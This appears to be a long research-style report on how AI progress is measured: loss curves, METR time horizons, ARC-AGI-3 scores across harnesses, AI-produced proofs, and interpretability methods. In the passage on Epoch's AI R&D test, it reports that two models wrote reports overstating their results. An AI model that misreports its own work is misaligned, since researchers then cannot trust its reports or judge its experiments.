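| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

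The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over 100 tokens, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 adds up to 15, so the model assigns about 3 million (e¹⁵) times as much probability to the code that actually came next.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A good predictor can compress text because it can encode likely tokens in few bits and unlikely ones in many. With ideal encoding, a loss of L corresponds to L/ln 2 bits per token, so OpenAI's code would shrink from about 1.43 bits per token with GPT-3.5 to 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76. To compress the code further, a model has to find more regularities in it, such as what a function is for and what its programmer will probably need next.

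### Creating abilities and eliciting them

Pachocki believes that pretraining creates abilities nobody designed, and that later methods mostly bring them out. According to KIberblick, he accepts that one of these methods, step-by-step reasoning, drastically improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

He expects further abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects them to transform the field. He does not know what they will be, and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them today. If he is right, a forecaster could predict when a model will reach that range but not what it will then be able to do.

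Pachocki's main evidence comes from mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's Slack. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

The burst of solutions to open problems is the closest thing in the labs' records to an ability appearing suddenly. But a problem counts as solved only when the solution is complete, so steady improvement could produce the same burst, as it can on any all-or-nothing test. Pachocki matched abilities to levels of loss after the models existed, and nobody had predicted those matches.

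Another difficulty, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the limit were 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the removable loss, and a further fall to 0.69 would remove 44% of the rest. If the limit were 0.20, those figures would be 21% and 12.5%. In Arora and Goyal's theory, halving the removable loss extends a model's competence from single skills to pairs of skills. A further fall of 0.07 could therefore matter a great deal or fairly little, depending on the limit.

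### The bend in early 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models did not fall at a steady rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. It fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onward.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models in the record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the lines met in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio depends on how one fits the lines. A Swedish report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* ("METR Suggests an Explanation for the Gap Between OpenAI's Perplexity and the Capability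 Measures", 2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times.

Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the remaining removable loss, so if computation grows by the same factor every year, the yearly falls in loss should get smaller. For the falls to grow instead, OpenAI must have increased its computation unusually quickly, found much better data or methods, or changed something that affects the measurement.

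gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that two years of delayed progress arrived at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during that time. Around March 2026 it had a new model, code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI also had computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it.

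The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a similar history. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. Meanwhile, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. If it was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the delayed research and spare computing power.

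Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The blog also suggests that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. Suppose a model has a total error of 910 on a file of 1,000 tokens, which is a loss of 0.91 per token. If a new method splits the same file into 900 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 1.01. Such a change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the later bend look sharper, but it would not by itself explain a fall that began in 2026.

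The test text is also all code. A developer who adds more code to the pretraining data can lower the loss on code without making the model better at law or history. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in that data as one thing developers may still improve.

Techkoll reports that METR found no acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's own capability index to match the faster fall in loss. If that fall had brought a broad new ability, scores on many tests might have accelerated too. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that the trends differed because models vary in how well they use long written reasoning, and both indexes allow plenty of it. A model can therefore score much higher with hardly any change in loss, and OpenAI's progress may have come from different mixtures of better prediction and better reasoning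 at different times. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* ("Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curve and Reveals Three Powerful Internal Models", 2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a considerably higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

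*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. Nobody can therefore use the curves to work out which company has the better base model. After seeing Anthropic's curve, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's explanation, since the curve of a company with less delayed progress to release should bend less sharply.

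Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it misses what RL adds. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* ("Research from Anthropic", 2026), gives his figures on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models show that a lower loss does not even guarantee a higher score:

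| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but scored below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. It scored ten points above GPT-4o, which also answered without long reasoning. Better pretraining therefore seems to have helped, but over this range RL and longer reasoning helped more.

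Kaplan also warns that a developer can change the measured loss by organizing training or formatting the test text differently. KIberblick mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind showed in January 2026 that lower perplexity does not always mean a better model. These problems are serious when someone treats a particular number, such as 0.70, as the point where certain abilities begin, but less so when one company compares its own models under the same conditions, as OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do.

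### Longer tasks

Other records follow what models can do. The best known is METR's time horizon, which describes the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes, then fits a curve of roughly this form to the agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, an agent would complete about 89% of one-hour tasks but only 17% of forty-hour tasks.

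METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. KIberblick puts METR's latest figure at about 3.6 months, which means the horizon grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. At the faster rate, it would go from one working day to a month of working days in about 16 months, compared with about two and a half years at the slower rate.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are a source of error. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, ignores those who failed, and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. If the time estimates were consistently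 too high or too low by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be 4 hours or 23.

An error that grows with task difficulty would distort the doubling time, but one that affects every task equally would not, because it multiplies all the horizons by the same number. If METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, for example, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not check for this without more data from METR. The problem may become more important, since METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

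The time horizon measures success on long tasks, so it is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than pretraining loss is. But METR tests a model together with its harness, and improving either one can lengthen the horizon. Even with a fixed harness, the horizon could keep doubling because models make slightly fewer mistakes at each step, without any new mechanism in their weights.

### Did abilities accelerate?

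Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted the curves to results from earlier models and scored them on how well they predicted results from later models, mainly over the following six months, to avoid rewarding curves that merely matched the past.

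Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best overall. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that developers had not focused their RL training on such conditions. Only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which also makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers and RL therefore works well. A general ability ought to help with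 WeirdML too, so the exception is a reason to think the acceleration was at least partly confined to the kinds of tasks developers trained for.

Epoch could not separate the causes of the one-time jump because developers expanded reinforcement learning, taught models to write out their reasoning and gave them more computation for answering, all within the same few months. Since the jump coincided with these known changes, it is not evidence that a larger model had suddenly acquired something new.

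### One acceleration per company

The combined trend also hides differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2024–2026) separates the ECI scores by developer. The rate of progress among the best models roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but this was an acceleration by OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so each company's rate had doubled only once.

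METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI systems helping with research had probably caused much of the speedup, but had no decisive evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that Anthropic's training computation had not started growing faster. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but removed the details from its public report.

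nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply began large-scale RL for reasoning about a year after OpenAI and got the same benefit. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might also expect a second acceleration at OpenAI, whose researchers have capable coding agents too. But the scores are sparse and noisy, and a company could get help from both sources at once.

Combining these findings with the loss curves gives four changes of pace:

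| | Capability scores sped up | Pretraining loss began to fall faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid-to-late 2024 | Early 2026 |
| Anthropic | Late 2025 | During 2026, less clearly |

OpenAI's scores began rising faster while its loss was almost flat. Its loss later fell faster, but the trend in scores did not change again. A forecaster would have needed the scores to see the gains of 2024 and 2025, and the loss to see the change in pretraining.

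### What developers are scaling

The loss curves plot progress against time, so they combine the effect of larger training runs with everything else that developers improved. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart again with training computation in place of dates. One can write the combined effect as

C_eff = D × M × C

where C is the actual computation, and D and M are the savings from better data and better models. If better data let a developer reach the same performance with half the computation, D would be 2. The loss may fall because any of the three has grown, but only C is scale in the ordinary sense.

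Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate D from M. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly available collection of training text and one published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to much larger sets of text filtered by software. They trained small models on combinations of text and recipe from different years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, which is hard to compare between models trained on different text.

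By 2025, better data had reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, and adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the savings multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the computation.

The largest models in this experiment took only 10¹⁹ operations to train. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, and often far fewer. That limit is ten million times the figure for the experiment's largest models. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think their figures understate the value of model research, much of which made very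 large training runs possible. They did not study synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models. Developers now use it widely.

McCandlish's figure is still informative because he included models that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Anthropic evidently made much of its recent progress without enormous increases in computation per model. That weakens any forecast based on computation alone. It also makes it harder to say that an ability "emerged from scale" when the data, the training recipe and the RL changed along with the size of the run.

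A faster trend can bring a new kind of ability closer, but it isn't evidence that such an ability exists. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, compared with more than three years at the earlier rate. That difference matters a lot to anyone who shares Pachocki's expectations for that range. To find out whether a general ability appears there, OpenAI would have to give the same RL training and harness to several base models with losses above and below the range, then test them all on many unrelated tasks.

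## Tests of the strongest systems

Testing whether a model can cope with something new requires problems its developers could not have prepared it for. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, to provide such problems. When the test came out in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score, but only in one of the two harnesses used to test it.

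### Games without instructions

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and chooses an action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left of the screen.

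ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games designed to limit the use of prior knowledge. They rely on simple ideas such as solid objects, gravity and symmetry, but never on letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

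Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games, and ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden. It tests leading models on 55 of the hidden games, which it calls semi-private because the models run on outside servers and the games could leak. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few rules with them.

About ten members of the public tried each game, once each, at a testing center in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games because every game met this standard, but a typical person could not solve them all. The results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%.

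The score for each level depends on how many actions the system takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula as

level score = (h/a)²

where a is the system's number of actions and h is the median for first-time players who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the median player scores 25%. It can score at most 115% on a level and 100% on a game. Later levels count for more, with the fifth weighted five times as heavily as the first. If a system finishes three levels of a five-level game, taking twice the human number of actions on each, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%.

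A score of 100% is well above average human performance, because the median excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The formula can also make steady progress look sudden. ARC Prize stops a run once the system has taken five times the human number of actions on a level, so a system that needed six times as many on every level would score zero. Successors that needed three times and then 1.2 times as many would score 11% and 69%.

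### Different models in the same harness

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, but it passes each reply on to the next turn, so the model can leave notes for itself. In this harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored in a different harness.

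Since the harness stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the models themselves or from something else on OpenAI's servers. ARC Prize cannot see whether OpenAI gives its models extra tools there. But the models also played differently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of games played by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both models often noticed what an action did but failed to infer a rule from it. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes finished a level by luck and then applied a wrong theory to the next. Astra, by contrast, invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned.

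ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but did not claim that it was AGI. The step looks smaller alongside other companies' models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July, between the releases of Sol and Astra, though Anthropic's interface may have given it an advantage. A test for emergence would also need a series of models at closely spaced sizes, which OpenAI's models do not provide. OpenAI changed much more than size from one model to the next, and its pretraining loss was falling unusually fast in the same months.

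Some earlier models were probably better at working out rules than their scores suggested. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden games, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the puzzles depend on spatial layout, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. Even so, the model could infer unstated rules when it didn't have to read a large grid.

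A developer can still prepare a model for hidden games by having it invent and solve huge numbers of similar puzzles, then training it on the solutions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, found signs that models had learned the format of the foundation's earlier puzzles. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the right colors without being told the code. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, Astra's score would still reflect a real ability, but perhaps a narrower one than the ability to learn any new game.

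### Different harnesses around the same model

Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, which uses two features of OpenAI's interface. One preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarizes the older part of a long record instead of deleting it.

OpenAI had found in July how much these features mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open mathematical problem, yet it scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games, which puzzled OpenAI's staff. They discovered that the standard harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it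 wrote a sixth as much text.

The costs suggest that the adapter mostly stopped the harness from discarding Astra's own work, rather than supplying an ability that Astra lacked. Astra's best run cost $26,098 in the standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter. Across the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. A harness that adds a lot of extra work usually makes a model more expensive to run. One such harness, described by Chollet and colleagues, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

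The adapter contains no information about the games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, thinks general settings like this are fair if every customer can use them, but he objects to harnesses built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
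|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depended heavily on reasoning effort in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, presumably because a model that retains information about how a game works does not have to infer it again before each move.

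With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. If the setting really turned private reasoning off, the adapter had none to preserve, and most of the 61.5-point gain must have come from keeping a better record of the game. Oddly, "none" beat "low" in the standard harness, possibly because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize turned both features on together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

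Memory alone does not explain the 99.9%, because other models gained different amounts from similar features. The table includes later results from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

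Even on the easier games, Sol scored below the estimated average for people. If the adapter had supplied the whole ability, Sol should have come close to 100% too. Astra's result therefore depended on something in the model that Sol lacked, and on a harness that let Astra use it.

People remember their earlier moves, so it is strange to compare them with a model whose harness erases its reasoning. But Astra's memory of a game is stored outside its weights, which don't change from one game to the next. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), which mostly tested small models on the foundation's easiest puzzles, training a model's weights on a short stream of puzzles helped it solve new ones, but storing the lessons in the harness did not. So a system can learn one game very efficiently without getting better at learning the next.

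### Harnesses that do more of the work

Some harnesses give models a method as well as a memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with no change to its weights. Part of that score came from replaying every game on which Sol had scored below 80, with more reasoning, and keeping the better result.

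High scores on the public games mean little by themselves because harness builders can study the games first. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. A more serious harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Results from ARC Prize's annual competition, in which systems run on limited hardware without internet access, are harder to dismiss. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed version of an openly available Qwen model. The harness had the model test ideas with a few actions at a time and keep files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out. By comparison, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in ARC Prize's *Results*,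 though on a different set of games. Frieder also used RL to improve the weights for one of the submissions and attributes the performance to many choices together, so it cannot be credited to the harness alone.

If a model could build such a harness itself, the harness would be partly a product of its weights. Astra did some of this when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting and predicting patrols. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) asked leading models to build a complete harness, play five games with it, then revise it twice. Over 27 trials, the scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and the revisions did not reliably improve performance on other games.

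ARC-AGI-3 may be unusually sensitive to the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites results from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which one model's scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while twelve models' scores in one harness differed by 16.8. In a different comparison, one model's scores differed by 27.4 points across five harnesses. A harness that raises one model's score can lower another's, so there is no standard "harness effect" to subtract from every score.

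A more direct test of what a harness contributes is to train a second model, no larger than the first, to do without the harness what the first does with it. If the second model succeeds, the harness was not making up for a lack of size. Researchers tried this on nested brackets and the puzzle game Sokoban in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026). Testing Astra this way would require access to its weights or a great many recordings of its play.

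### Astra on other tests

If Astra had gained a new ability that helped with many unrelated tasks, its scores on other benchmarks should have risen too. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found no such pattern. Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Its hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, and it did better at long office-style tasks. But it did worse on banking support, scientific programming, reasoning over long texts and a set of economically valuable tasks.

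An average can hide a new ability, and a change of settings can lower a score without any loss of ability. Artificial Analysis also replaced the index with a harder version the next day. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a broad improvement in the weights. They fit better with large gains in particular areas, such as exploring unfamiliar games, and small gains or losses elsewhere.

### Proofs of open problems

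Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether an ability is in a model's weights. Nobody has published the answers, so the model cannot have memorized them. Working on a proof also requires little besides text.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt each. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

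With only one prompt, a mathematician cannot steer the model past its mistakes, so the ideas must have come from the system. But one prompt can start a long process involving many attempts and tools, and the prompt count does not show how much of this happened. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. That success rate would make a system useless for most paid work, but it is exceptionally high for open problems, and failures do little harm in mathematics because researchers can check proofs and discard the bad ones.

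Proofs and refutations of several famous conjectures followed that autumn, with varying amounts of help from people and software. In late October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with its size. Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. In November a startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider (2026) in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott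 Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result means that some formulas that are easy to write down cannot be calculated with a practical number of additions and multiplications. Also in November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

The evidence that an ability is in the model's weights is strongest where the model worked alone. Where a mathematician or a research system that ran for days was involved, outsiders would need a record of the work to know which ideas came from the model.

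These results cover very different parts of mathematics and computer science, so the underlying ability is broad within those fields. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organizers go further and think that proving theorems and playing ARC-AGI-3 both draw on the same skills of finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. GPT-5.6 Sol's results count against this view. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, yet even with its memory intact it scored 38.3% on games for which the average person's estimated score is 48%. The unfamiliar grids may have held it back, but the gap between its performance in mathematics and in these games shows that its intelligence is not evenly general.

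### Research without a quick check

Sol was also tested on original AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not match the human method, even though they already knew about that method.

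In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness. They gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Proofs are easy to check, which favors today's models, but a new training method must be tested in slow, expensive experiments whose results are partly noise. The model must also decide which idea to test next and when a disappointing result is a reason to give up. An overstated report is a particularly bad sign here, because a researcher who misjudges one experiment will probably choose the next one badly.

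These studies are small, and the models Epoch tested were weaker than those behind the autumn's proofs. The results are evidence of a gap in 2026, not of a permanent limit. Such gaps are also hard to keep measuring, because once a method is public, the next generation of models may be trained on descriptions of it, and researchers have to find another discovery to test them on.

### What behavior alone can show

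When a system solves a problem whose answer it could not have seen, it clearly has the ability, at least in that harness, but a failure may come from the test itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from scoring almost nothing to clearing every level after the format changed, and Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI stopped the harness from erasing its reasoning.

Even when comparisons across harnesses show that an improvement depends on the weights, researchers cannot tell from scores alone what changed in the weights. One model might have a single mechanism for working out unfamiliar rules, while another might have thousands of narrower methods that together cover the same games and proofs. Both could get the same scores on every existing test and differ only on problems that the narrower methods do not cover, which researchers cannot identify in advance.

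Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is still trying to devise such tasks, and plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027. A model could eventually meet Chollet's standard with or without a single general mechanism, so researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether one was responsible.

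## Evidence from inside large models

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes with those weights, change with every token. In OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, each of the 64 layers passes the next layer a list of 5,120 activations for each token. Anything the model works out about a text before it answers must be somewhere in these lists.

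### Reading and altering activations

The simplest way to read activations is probing. Researchers run many texts through a model, record the activations at one layer, and train a small separate program, the probe, to use those activations to predict some fact about each text, such as whether it is in the past tense. If the probe's predictions are accurate on new texts, the activations contain that information.

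A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, even though the task requires no planning.

Researchers test what information a model uses by altering its activations and watching the output. In activation patching, a common method described by Kendiukhov, they save the activations from one part of the model while it reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", then paste them into the same place while it reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that part carries information that determines the answer. Researchers can also erase that part's activations and see whether a right answer becomes wrong.

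In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues used both approaches on the small Othello network that Krakauer and colleagues later discussed as a possible example of emergence. Li's team had given the network only lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Using probes, they could still tell from its activations which squares were empty and which color occupied the others. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in that position.

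### Tracing features in Claude

Probing and patching work best when researchers already know what to look for. It is harder to discover what a model is doing, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this by training a more readable substitute for parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its basic form, the substitute for one layer computes

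z = f(W·h + b)

output ≈ V·z + c

Here h is the list of activations entering the layer, and z is a much longer list of "features", nearly all zero on any given token. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make the output match the original layer's as closely as possible. The simple function f helps keep z mostly zero. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, such as texts about Texas. They then calculate how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer, and draw the most important links as a graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they check it by suppressing or boosting the same features in Claude itself.

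Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento", so the model did use Texas as an intermediate step.

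Haiku also planned ahead in poems. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the end of the line and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted a planned word of their own in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because the tool missed some or because the model did not always plan.

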